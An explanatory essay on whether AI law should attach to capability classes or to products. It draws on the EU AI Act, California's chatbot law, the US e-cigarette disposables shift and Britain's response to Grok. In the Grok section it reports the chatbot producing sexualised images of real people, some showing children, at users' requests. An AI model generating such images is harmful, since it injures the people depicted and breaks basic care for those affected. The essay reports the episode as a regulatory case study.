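# Regulating AI by capability class rather than by product

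## What can a rule about AI attach to?

Regulating AI by capability class means placing legal duties on AI models according to what they can do, whichever product contains them. The more familiar approach is to write duties for one kind of product, such as companion chatbots, or one kind of use, such as screening job applicants. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. It criticizes the media for describing all these bills as "AI legislation", although they deal with matters as different as deepfakes and biased decision-making software.

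Interest in capability classes comes from a weakness in product rules. Today's leading AI models are general, so one model can write an essay, describe a photograph and hold a conversation, and its owner can sell those abilities through many products at once. A rule that names one product may leave the same abilities unregulated in the others. Whether duties on the model would fix this depends a good deal on exactly what the law applies to, and the terms for that are easy to confuse.

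### One model, four outlets

When a company trains a network on a very large collection of text and pictures, the resulting AI model consists of a set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and an architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers fit together. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents but found no consistent definition. They proposed their own, in which a model is the trained parameters and architecture, and an AI system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes much the same distinction. Under Recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model needs additional components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

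The company now uses its model in four ways. Its social media service gains a feature that edits photos and chats with the user. A standalone app offers the same chat and picture tools under a different name. The company also opens an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and get answers back. One API customer, a medical software firm, builds a tool that drafts X-ray reports for hospital radiologists.

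So there is one model and at least three systems: the feature, the app and the hospital tool. The programming interface is a borderline case because it is a kind of interface, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats supplying a model through one as a way of putting the model itself on the market.

A product is a distinct thing a company offers customers, and where one product ends and another begins depends partly on packaging. The photo feature could count as a product or as part of a much larger one, the social media service. A use is what somebody does with the product, and a sector is the field in which they do it, here health care. People can easily use a product for something its provider didn't intend. A radiologist, for example, could paste an X-ray into the standalone app. The AI Act deals with this partly through the term "intended purpose". *Article 3*, a European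 Commission page that reproduces the Act's definitions, explains the term as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The company in the example is the provider of the model and of its own app, and the medical software firm is the provider of the hospital tool. The Act calls the hospital a "deployer" because it uses the tool under its own authority. American chatbot laws instead bind the "operator", the organisation that makes the bot available to the public, regardless of whose model the bot uses, according to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*.

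The remaining option is the deployment channel, the route by which a model reaches its users. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a model counts as placed on the EU market and give nine examples, including a programming interface, a direct download, a physical copy, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. The ninth is use in a company's internal process, if that process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Channel and product overlap, because an app is both. But the channel matters separately because a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or switch it off, while a company that has published the weights cannot recall them.

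Courts already have to distinguish between these layers. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that components added around the model had elicited the obscene output.

### Five triggers

A legal duty needs a trigger, a fact that brings a person or thing under the law. Five kinds of trigger recur in AI law.

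- A product trigger is membership of a defined kind of product. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like replies and are capable of meeting a user's social needs.
- A use trigger is the purpose or sector in which someone applies AI. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, outside medical and safety uses, a clause that Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes.
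- A capability trigger is what the model can do. The AI Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, places additional duties on general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.
- A channel trigger is the route of release. Under the same Act, publishing a general-purpose model's weights under a genuinely free and open-source licence relieves the provider of some documentation duties, unless the model belongs to the top tier.
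- A company trigger is a feature of the firm, such as its revenue. California now makes social media platforms liable for statutory damages when their lack of ordinary care injures a child, but only platforms with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

Few statutes use only one trigger. The California liability rule applies to large social media platforms, so it combines a product trigger with a company trigger. It does not single out AI developers, though some proposals do. The open-source provision differs from the others because its channel trigger removes duties instead of imposing them. The AI Act uses several triggers in layers. Its opening statement of scope, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the placing on the market of AI systems and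 of general-purpose models separately. A law could also attach at other points. Curl and Rozenshtein map seven kinds of actor, from chip designers and cloud companies to the end user.

California's chatbot law is a product rule in the sense that matters here, although its definition uses the language of capability. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a chatbot can fall under the law if it is capable of meeting emotional needs, even if it was not designed to. That probably covers most general chatbots that can hold a conversation over several turns, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* accordingly lists the law under "capability-based definitions". But the statute excludes bots used only for customer service or for a business's operations, bots confined to talk about a video game, and certain voice-controlled speakers. In the imagined case, the standalone app is very likely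 a companion chatbot and the hospital tool very likely is not, although the same model answers in both.

### Trigger and duty

A law's trigger determines who or what it covers, and its duties are what the covered party must do. Legislators can change one without changing the other. The California law defines a companion chatbot in one section and sets out the duties in others. The operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would be misled, maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and by default remind users it knows to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. In September 2026 the state went further for companion chatbots used by children. According to Xinhua, the new law requires independent safety audits and sets default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day.

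Similar triggers can carry very different duties. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares such statutes. Most of those with specific protections for minors require reasonable measures against certain outputs, such as sexually explicit content. Connecticut instead makes capability part of the duty rather than the trigger. It forbids offering the bot to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" any of a list of harmful interactions.

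The date a rule takes effect can also change separately from what the rule covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that an amending act, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for products already under EU safety law. The categories remain in the Act.

Arguments about AI regulation often confuse what triggers a rule with what the rule forbids. In May 2024 the policy analyst Sam Hammond wrote that rules based on "use" or "risk" tend to reach far more of the economy than rules aimed at a technology. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, called this a serious misunderstanding and argued for rules on conduct. It argued that fraud is fraud whatever the tool, and that software that reads faces needs no special ban when people lawfully read faces all the time. A reply beneath the post, evidently Hammond's,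 agreed that the European ban was far too broad but asked what the misunderstanding was, since the original point was about how to identify the leading laboratories for oversight. Hammond was mostly discussing the trigger and Hyperdimensional mostly what the law should forbid, so both could be right.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful objection to model-level rules. It distinguishes the regulatory target, the thing a rule governs, from the regulatory objective, the outcome the rule is meant to secure. When software is built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants, the target makes the objective obvious. This is not true of a general-purpose model, which may help to choose tenants, write children's stories and debug code, because the concerns in each case (discrimination, unsuitable content, security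 holes) have little in common. The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computation behind it, and Wang and colleagues consider these poor proxies for most of the harms. They would reserve such proxies for severe and plausible risks that rules on use cannot practically address.

The strength of this objection depends on the duty. It is persuasive against a model-level duty to prevent bias in hiring, because the bias depends heavily on how an employer sets up and uses the tool. It is much weaker against a duty to protect a model from theft, one of the duties the AI Act places on its top tier, because that duty concerns the model itself.

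### What a capability class is

A capability class is a group of models that the law treats alike because of what they can do. The main existing example is the AI Act's top tier, which covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines state that this level is not fixed and will shift as models improve. In principle, a model could belong to the class when it is released and look ordinary two years later.

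A rule could use a capability threshold, a line set by performance on tests. Legislators more often use a compute threshold, a line set by the amount of calculation that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute serves as a proxy for capability because more of it has generally produced more capable models. A company also has to budget for compute before a large training run begins, so it can know early whether the law will apply. Under the AI Act, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to have the capabilities that define the regulated class. The provider may argue that it lacks them, and the Commission may add a model to the class even if it falls below the threshold.

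The attraction of regulating by capability class is that, if the imagined model belongs to the class, its developer owes the same model-level duties whether people encounter the model in the social media feature, the app or the hospital.

### Four events that look alike

A regulated ability can turn up somewhere a rule does not reach for quite different reasons, which call for different responses, though people tend to say simply that a company has found a loophole.

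The company may have set out to escape the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, runs against its intent and is more profitable than compliance. Its examples include seed producers who, after the EU regulated genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to obtain plants with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. The paper reports little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act, which was still new, and many of the strategies it describes are hypotheses supported by precedents from other fields.

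Companies also move features between products for reasons unrelated to regulation. If a law covers only standalone chatbot apps, a company might close its app and keep the chatbot inside its social media service because its users already spend their time there. This is still product shifting, which means offering a regulated capability through a product the rule does not cover, and users lose the law's protection whether or not the company intended to avoid the law. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence of motive, such as internal documents or suspicious timing, but a regulator who cares only about the result may not need to.

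In other cases, the rule never covered the product. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined a group of state chatbot bills and found that all but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have spared companies such as Meta and Google. Under such a bill, the imagined social media feature would have been outside the law from the start. Such gaps can be deliberate. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. These exemptions are visible in a bill's text, and legislators can still remove them. Some exemptions are sensible. Of the twelve statutes that Tobey and colleagues compare, all but Hawaii's exclude bots for business purposes or other narrow functions, and few people would want suicide-prevention protocols in a program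 that tracks parcels.

Finally, a company may actually leave. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition firm, went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. People in the places it left did not get the same service through another product. Whether such a withdrawal is good or bad depends on what one thinks of the service, but it is not evidence that the rule missed its target.

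A restriction on a product can also leave a problem in the underlying model unresolved. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in the country over the personal data used to train its model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the contested data may by then have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not address.

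## Why does a rule that names a product fail when the product changes?

If a law covers only standalone chatbot apps, a company could close its app and direct users to the chat feature in its social media service. It will do so only if each step in a series succeeds.

### From one product to another

Legislators usually write a rule's definition around the product that is causing trouble at the time. This is sensible because it lets them describe the harm closely and exclude products such as parcel trackers. But anyone who reads the definition can also see which products fall outside it.

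The company then needs a cheap way to offer the same ability in one of those products. A maker of physical goods may have to build a new production line, but an AI company has already paid for the expensive part, the trained model, and may need little more than a new interface and new settings for a second app. The ability is also hard to separate from the rest of the model. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that the teaching skill and general knowledge that make a model a good tutor for children could also help a dangerous criminal, and that the helpful and dangerous abilities are fairly inseparable. However, Leicht is arguing against product rules in general and gives no examples of companies moving an ability to another product to escape a rule.

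Users also have to move to the second product. They will if it offers what they valued in the first, and they may hardly notice the change if they already have an account there.

Finally, the move is worthwhile only if the company benefits before a new rule takes effect. A company can release a new feature within weeks, while legislators have to notice the problem, agree on a new definition, pass it and usually give companies time to comply.

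### What the company gains by moving

In a hypothetical case, a company earns 100 from a capability in product A and spends 30 complying with a rule on that product, which leaves 70. If it offers the capability through product B, which the rule does not cover, it loses 10 because some users do not follow and spends 10 on the launch. That leaves 80, so the company moves the capability to product B. If use is proportional to earnings before costs, about 90% of the use continues without the rule's protection.

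If the duty also applies to the capability in product B, the company pays the 30 there too. Moving would leave it only 50, so it stays with product A and complies. But a rule on a capability needs a line between the models it covers and the rest, and the company may be able to keep its model below that line. If doing so costs 15 in lost earnings, the company keeps 85, compared with 70 if it complies.

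| The company's choice | Rule on product A | Rule on the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in product A and comply | 70 | 70 |
| Move to product B | 80 | 50 |
| Slip below the capability line | 55 | 85 |

(The 55 is what remains if the company weakens its model and still has to comply with the product rule, which takes no notice of capability.)

Under a product rule, a company will move to another product if moving costs less than complying. Under a capability rule, it must pay to comply whichever product it sells, so it has no reason to move, but it will get below the capability line if that costs less than complying. Switching to a capability rule therefore replaces one escape route with another, and helps only if the new route is too expensive to be worth taking. In the example, the new route is cheaper, at 15 against 20.

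The public benefits when a company gets below a legal threshold by making its model less capable. But if the company changes only what the law measures, for instance by keeping its training run just under a compute limit, the model may be just as capable even though the duty no longer applies.

A strict product rule can protect fewer people than a mild one. In the example, moving costs 20, so a rule costing 15 would keep the company in product A, with all its users covered, while a rule costing 30 drives it out. Moving also becomes more attractive over time, because a company pays for a launch once but may have to pay for compliance every year. If the other figures are annual, three years in product A bring in 210 and three years in product B bring in 260, so the advantage of moving grows from 10 in the first year to 50 over three. A company that already runs product B has no launch to pay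 for.

### Flavoured e-cigarettes

The American e-cigarette market is a well-measured test of this reasoning. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its authority to e-cigarettes, which made it illegal to sell a new one without the agency's authorization. The FDA put off enforcing this for years. By 2019, 27.5% of high-school students had vaped in the previous 30 days.

In January 2020 the FDA announced which unauthorized products it would pursue first. The revised version of that policy, *Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products* (2020), names cartridge-based e-cigarettes in any flavour except tobacco and menthol. It defines a cartridge as a small enclosed unit designed to fit within or operate as part of the device. A footnote gives "completely self-contained, disposable products" as an example of what this definition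 excludes.

The FDA had several reasons for singling out cartridges. Most young users named a cartridge product as their usual brand, and a single brand held about 70% of the market. The devices were easy to hide and needed almost no assembly. The agency also wanted to spare small vape shops, which mostly sold other types, and to keep some options open for adults trying to give up cigarettes. The policy also gave priority to enforcement against any product, including disposables, that was marketed to minors or sold without adequate measures to keep it from them. But a fruit-flavoured disposable was a target only if it met one of those conditions, while a fruit-flavoured cartridge was a target regardless.

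Official survey figures in *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020) show that, among high-school students who vaped, the share who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. The number of these disposable users rose from roughly 100,000 to 790,000, while the total number of high-school vapers fell from 4.11 million to 3.02 million. Among middle-school vapers, the share rose from 3.0% to 15.2%.

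These figures, often the first evidence people cite, are weaker evidence about the policy than they seem. Students answered the survey between 16 January and 16 March 2020, and the new enforcement began on 6 February, so some answered before it began and the rest within six weeks afterward.

The shift to disposables had also begun earlier. Ali, Diaz and colleagues (2020), in *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type*, used checkout data from ordinary shops and found that disposables rose from 10.3% of units sold in August 2019 to 19.8% by May 2020. Meanwhile, JUUL, the leading cartridge brand, was voluntarily withdrawing flavours. It took its fruit flavours out of shops in November 2018 and off its website in October 2019, then dropped mint in November 2019. Between August 2019 and May 2020, mint fell from 47.6% of cartridge sales to 0.3%, while menthol, which remained available,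 rose from 10.7% to 61.8%. Commenters on a draft of the FDA's policy had warned of such a shift between flavours. The agency added mint to the flavours it targeted, but not menthol.

The later sales figures fit the mechanism better. *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* (Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that shop sales of cartridges in mint, fruit and similar flavours stopped after the announcement. Disposables rose from 24.7% of units sold in January 2020 to 51.8% in December 2022, and total sales rose by 46.6%. By then, about four in five disposables sold were in flavours other than tobacco, menthol or mint. (The January figure is already higher than the earlier study's figure for May, so the two series should not be joined.) The policy removed the products it named from ordinary shops, but buyers could still get the flavours in disposables.

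Sales data cannot show whether the same people switched products. In *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands*, Kasza, Hammond and colleagues (2023) followed 9,088 young people who were aged 12 to 17 in 2019 and interviewed them again in 2021. If the policy had made people quit, users of the targeted sweet-flavoured cartridges should have quit more often than other vapers, but 51.5% of them were still vaping, against 47.6% of those who had used other known products, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the sweet-flavoured cartridge users who were still vaping, 84% had switched to a product outside the policy's main target.

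This is the best evidence of the three, but only 291 people in the sample had used the targeted products, so a small effect on quitting could have gone undetected. Kasza and colleagues also note that JUUL use fell among young people in England and Canada, which had no restrictions on particular devices, so some of the switching would probably have happened anyway. The pandemic, an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries and a higher legal age for buying tobacco all came at about the same time. These events help explain why youth vaping fell overall, but they are not evidence that targeting cartridges made cartridge users quit.

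In the worked example, a single company moves its own capability. In the e-cigarette market, much of the new business went to other companies' brands, such as Elf Bar and Breeze Smoke, while the best-known cartridge brands kept selling cartridges. A rival has no compliant product to give up, so it does not compare 80 with 70. It enters if serving the users the rule has left looking for an alternative would bring in more than it costs. A product rule can therefore fail even if every company it covers obeys it and does not move its capability.

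The original problem can shrink even as users switch products. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) reports that by 2025 only 7.1% of high-school students vaped, although 70.7% of those who did used disposables. In May 2026 the FDA withdrew the 2020 policy. Its replacement, *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), acknowledges that young people's habits have changed and sets priorities mainly by how far a product's application for authorization has progressed, whatever the type of device.

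A broader rule might have worked better from the start. Massachusetts comprehensively restricts flavoured e-cigarettes and enforces the restriction well, and Ali and colleagues report large, sustained falls in total sales there. However, the national sales data in their own study omit online sellers and vape shops, where some buyers may go instead. Kasza and colleagues also cite surveys that found young people still using flavoured e-cigarettes in states with comprehensive restrictions.

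### From tobacco to nicotine

In another part of the same market, lawmakers replaced a narrow definition with a class. The FDA's authority originally covered products "made or derived from tobacco". In July 2020 the agency told Puff Bar, a disposable brand popular with teenagers, to stop selling its flavoured e-cigarettes. According to the American Lung Association, the company returned in March 2021 with "tobacco-free" products containing synthetic nicotine, which is the same drug but doesn't come from the source named in the law.

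Congress took another year to respond. In March 2022 it extended the FDA's authority to products containing nicotine from any source, effective 14 April. The FDA explained that manufacturers had reportedly switched to nicotine not derived from tobacco to try to evade regulation, and that the change would extend regulation to these otherwise similar products. The law now covered nicotine products as a class, so a manufacturer could no longer escape it by changing where its nicotine came from.

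A manufacturer could still replace nicotine with a similar molecule. In October 2023, American vape shops began selling Spree Bar, an e-cigarette advertised as exempt from the FDA's authorization process. Its makers said it contained 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic relative of nicotine, and the laboratory tests in *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* supported this. According to *Marketing of nicotinamide as nicotine replacement in electronic cigarettes and smokeless tobacco*, the substance acts on the body's nicotine receptors at least as strongly as nicotine does. It has since spread beyond vaping. *Synthetic Nicotine Analogue, Nicotine and CBD in US-marketed “Tobacco-Free” Cigarettes* (Jabba, Caceres and colleagues, 2026) reports finding it in a brand of smoked cigarettes.

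The study of Spree Bar left it to the FDA to determine whether 6-methyl nicotine is a form of "nicotine" and raised the possibility of regulating it as a drug instead. The wider class had closed the gap that Congress was looking at, but its boundary was now open to dispute.

Lawmakers could define the class by effect, to cover anything that acts on the body as nicotine does. That would probably cover 6-methyl nicotine. But manufacturers could no longer tell from a chemical formula whether they had to comply. They would need tests, and experts could disagree about how similar an effect has to be. The definition might also cover medicines that act on the same receptors, unless lawmakers exempted them, and each exemption would need its own definition.

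AI law faces much the same choice. The AI Act's test of "high-impact capabilities" defines models by their effect, which makes the test hard to evade but also hard to apply. A compute threshold is closer to a chemical formula, since a company can check in advance whether its model meets the threshold but can also design around it.

### When a product rule holds

A company is unlikely to change its product to escape a rule if the change would cost more than complying. The medical software firm in the earlier example could hardly escape a rule on hospital tools by relabelling its X-ray product as a general chat app, because hospitals would stop buying it. Companies also have little reason to evade a rule that costs little to obey. Few would abandon a successful app to avoid telling users that they are talking to a machine.

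A rule that names a product makes sense when the product's form creates the harm. The FDA worried about exploding e-cigarette batteries as well as nicotine, and the battery hazard comes from the device. Likewise, if children are harmed by spending hours a day with an invented companion designed to keep them talking, the same model does no such harm in a tool that tracks parcels. California's time limits make sense on that view. The feature that matters is hard to identify, though. The FDA gave good reasons for worrying about small e-cigarettes that need no setup, but disposables can have those features as well as cartridge-based products.

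Product rules miss some harms even when nobody moves anything out of their reach. Leicht gives the example of smartphones and teenagers' mental health. If phones and social media did cause a decline, it came from their combined spread, and no decision about a single product would have prevented it. Leicht also notes that product rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

A company gains little by switching products if a general law already covers the conduct, as fraud law does whatever tool the fraudster uses. But this depends heavily on enforcement, as e-cigarettes show. Unauthorized disposables were illegal throughout, as was selling any e-cigarette to a minor. The FDA acknowledged in 2020 that it could not act against every illegal product, so it set enforcement priorities, partly by product. Although the statute covered the whole class, companies in practice faced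 a product rule. The same could happen with a law on capable AI models if the regulator only has enough staff to pursue the best-known apps.

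## Has this happened with AI products?

The evidence is thinner for AI than for e-cigarettes. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it fits the pattern only in part. A British law covered Grok on Musk's social media service but largely did not cover it in a separate app. However, this gap in the law existed before the scandal that made it widely known.

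### Grok on X and Grok by itself

Grok has an account on X, the social media service, where users can address it in a public post and get a public reply. xAI also offers it as a standalone app and website, where users talk to it privately.

Around the start of 2026, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results as replies, and some showed children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In an update published on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it was examining whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading on its platform, and to take them down quickly.

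X restricted the feature in two steps. On 9 January it began accepting image requests to the Grok account only from paying subscribers, so anyone who paid could still use the feature. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

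Both steps concerned Grok on X. Within days the Guardian reported that its journalists had used the standalone Grok tool to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X. Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that they could still make nude images on Grok's own website. These tests show that the ability remained in the standalone product after X had restricted it in Grok on X, but not how many people moved from one to the other. Without such figures, nobody can measure the effect as researchers did for disposable e-cigarettes.

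### Why the law covered one and not the other

The Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content, attaches its duties to kinds of service. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* lists them as services on which people share material with other users, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot therefore escapes the Act altogether, as Ofcom explained in February, if it meets all of these conditions:

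- its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Standalone Grok probably did not qualify for this full exemption, since it can search the web. Ofcom was also considering whether to investigate xAI under the rule that services publishing pornography must check their users' ages. But the Act may cover one function of a chatbot and not another. Its duties on illegal content apply to material that users share with each other or find through a search. They do not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, so Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images.

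The Act covered the spread of illegal images but mostly not their production. Suppose someone asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph. If they ask Grok's account on X, other people can see the reply, and X has duties concerning it. If they use the standalone app and keep the picture, the provider has no duty under the illegal-content rules. If they later upload it to X, the duties begin then and fall on X.

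Other law partly covered this gap. Ofcom notes that creating such an image, or asking for one, became an offence in itself from 6 February. The offence applies whichever product a person uses, but it binds the person making the request and does not require xAI to build a system that refuses it.

The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act is the reverse of the one in the American state bills that exempted chatbots built into another service. Legislators wrote the Act's definitions around social networks and search engines. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that Parliament passed the Act nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, yet it mainly reflects concerns that predate such tools.

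Grok is therefore an example of a product that the rule never covered. xAI had offered Grok outside X for about a year when the scandal began, so the timing doesn't suggest evasion, and nothing published so far shows that xAI designed the standalone service around the Act's definitions. Musk's companies did first tighten restrictions on the product that Ofcom could investigate, but they could have done so out of concern for their reputation as well as concern about the regulator, because the pictures on X were the ones everybody could see.

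The government also knew roughly the limits of the Act's coverage. On 8 December 2025, weeks before the scandal, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the Act regulated generative AI services that let users share content or that searched live websites. This implied that chatbots that did neither were not covered.

### The British repair

On 16 February 2026 the government promised to act on AI chatbots. DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported that providers would become responsible for preventing "illegal or harmful content". The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) described a narrower promise, to bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Ministers put the narrower version into law.

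In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the UK ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services". They amended a crime bill already before Parliament to give the government a power to impose duties on chatbots later, by regulations. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), from the Home Office and two other departments, explains that ministers did not yet have evidence about which duties would work, and did not want to wait for another suitable bill once they had it.

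The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April. The Act defines an "AI service" as anything offered online that is wholly or partly "capable" of producing AI content, however small a share of the service that content is. This is a capability test, but it applies to services rather than models. It applies whether or not users can share the results or the chatbot searches the web, so the distinction that protected standalone Grok no longer matters. Because the definition includes services that are only partly capable of producing AI content, it also covers a chatbot inside a larger product.

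This definition is broad enough to cover the imagined hospital tool that drafts X-ray reports, if it ran online, and an email program that suggests replies. The government plainly doesn't intend to treat all of these like Grok. The Act lets ministers exempt specified kinds of service, set thresholds, and make different rules for different kinds of service or for different functions within one. The memorandum presents these powers as a way to keep the rules proportionate, which is reasonable. But if ministers exempt productivity tools, for example, a company will have a reason to describe its chatbot as one. The broad class in the statute could become a list of products again by the time the regulations are finished.

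The power also lets ministers act only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious offences. That may leave out a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to talk to it all night, which is not necessarily illegal. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) mentions separate British plans to ban sexual chatbot conversations with minors and require breaks for users under 18.

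On 8 December 2026, the government began consulting on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, and that the consultation is about how to close the gap, not whether to. According to The News International, the category would consist of user-facing generative AI services, with targeted exemptions. It would include companion chatbots and generators of images, video, audio and code. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) also lists tools that act on a user's behalf among the services under consideration.

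Providers in the new category would have to assess how likely their chatbot or generator is to produce illegal material, and then reduce that risk. Those that failed to do so could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

| Date | Event | Days since Ofcom contacted X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X | 0 |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to subscribers | 4 |
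| 14 January | X announces wider restrictions | 9 |
| 3 February | Ofcom explains the gap in the Act | 29 |
| 16 February | Government promises to close it | 42 |
| 29 April | Power to amend the Act becomes law | 114 |
| 8 December | Consultation opens | 337 |
| 26 January 2027 | Consultation closes | 386 |

The consultation will close nearly 13 months after Ofcom contacted X. The government then plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, so the delay would be 13 to 24 months. Both Houses must approve the regulations, and companies may get further time to comply.

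Most of the delay came after Parliament had granted the power, which took less than four months. The consultation opened more than seven months later. The government may have used some of that time well, since it had to decide what to do about a very wide range of services. Still, X changed Grok's behaviour twice in nine days. If a company wanted to move an ability out of a rule's reach, and fixing the rule took as long as it has in Britain, the company would have a year or more to profit from the move.

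The Crime and Policing Act also creates offences of making, adapting, possessing or supplying generators of child sexual abuse images or of fake intimate images, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains. The offence concerning child abuse is partly aimed at AI models optimised for making such images, which earlier law did not cover. It can apply to a model on a home computer, where there may be no online service for Ofcom to regulate. But the Act's wording covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating such images, and Grok is a general tool. A prosecutor would probably struggle to show that it fits that description, so the offence does not replace the planned duties on services. The EU has banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images.

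### Sora was a withdrawal

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, an app for generating short videos from written descriptions and sharing them in a feed. The company said it needed to focus as demand for computing power grew, and that Sora's researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world for robotics. It also decided not to put video generation in ChatGPT.

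If a legislature had passed a law in 2025 requiring Sora to label its videos and get people's consent before showing their likeness, that law would now apply to nothing. OpenAI stopped offering the regulated ability to the public, for stated reasons unrelated to such a rule, so this would be a withdrawal rather than an evasion of the law. Clearview AI's departure from Europe was also a withdrawal, but privacy law was the main cause.

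This case differs from product shifting because OpenAI decided not to give ChatGPT's users the same video tool when it closed Sora. If it had, the imagined law would have stopped applying while people went on making the videos.

A law that applies to no current product does little harm while the ability is off the market. It becomes a problem if OpenAI brings video back in another form, or if Sora's former users move to a competitor such as standalone Grok, which already makes video. A law on "AI video apps" might cover a close imitation of Sora but miss a chatbot that produces the same clips on request, much as the American policy on cartridges left other companies free to sell disposables. Applying the duty to any product that makes realistic video would fix this, but legislators would still have to decide how realistic the video must be and whether film studios' editing software counts.

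### California's companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 has not yet led to a documented case of product shifting, but its definition of the bots it covers suggests where to look for one. The main test is whether a bot can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over multiple interactions.

California's statute can cover a chatbot inside a social media service as well as a separate app, so it avoids both the gap in British law and the exemption for embedded chatbots in other states' bills. Most of the uncertainty is about its exclusions. The statute does not cover bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance.

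A company could try to use this by renaming its general assistant a productivity tool. The word "only" makes that difficult, because an assistant that thousands of people confide in every night is not used only for productivity, whatever its name. But the company might answer that it offers the assistant solely for work and can't control what people type. The definition does not specify whether the company's purpose or the users' behaviour is what counts. Under the AI Act's "intended purpose" concept, the company's description would matter far more.

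The remaining exclusions depend on what the bot can do. A video game character is exempt only if it limits its replies to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice-controlled speaker is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user and its replies are unlikely to stir the user's emotions. The speaker may lose its exemption if the manufacturer gives it a more capable model and a memory of past conversations. The FDA's definition of a cartridge excluded disposables without any such conditions.

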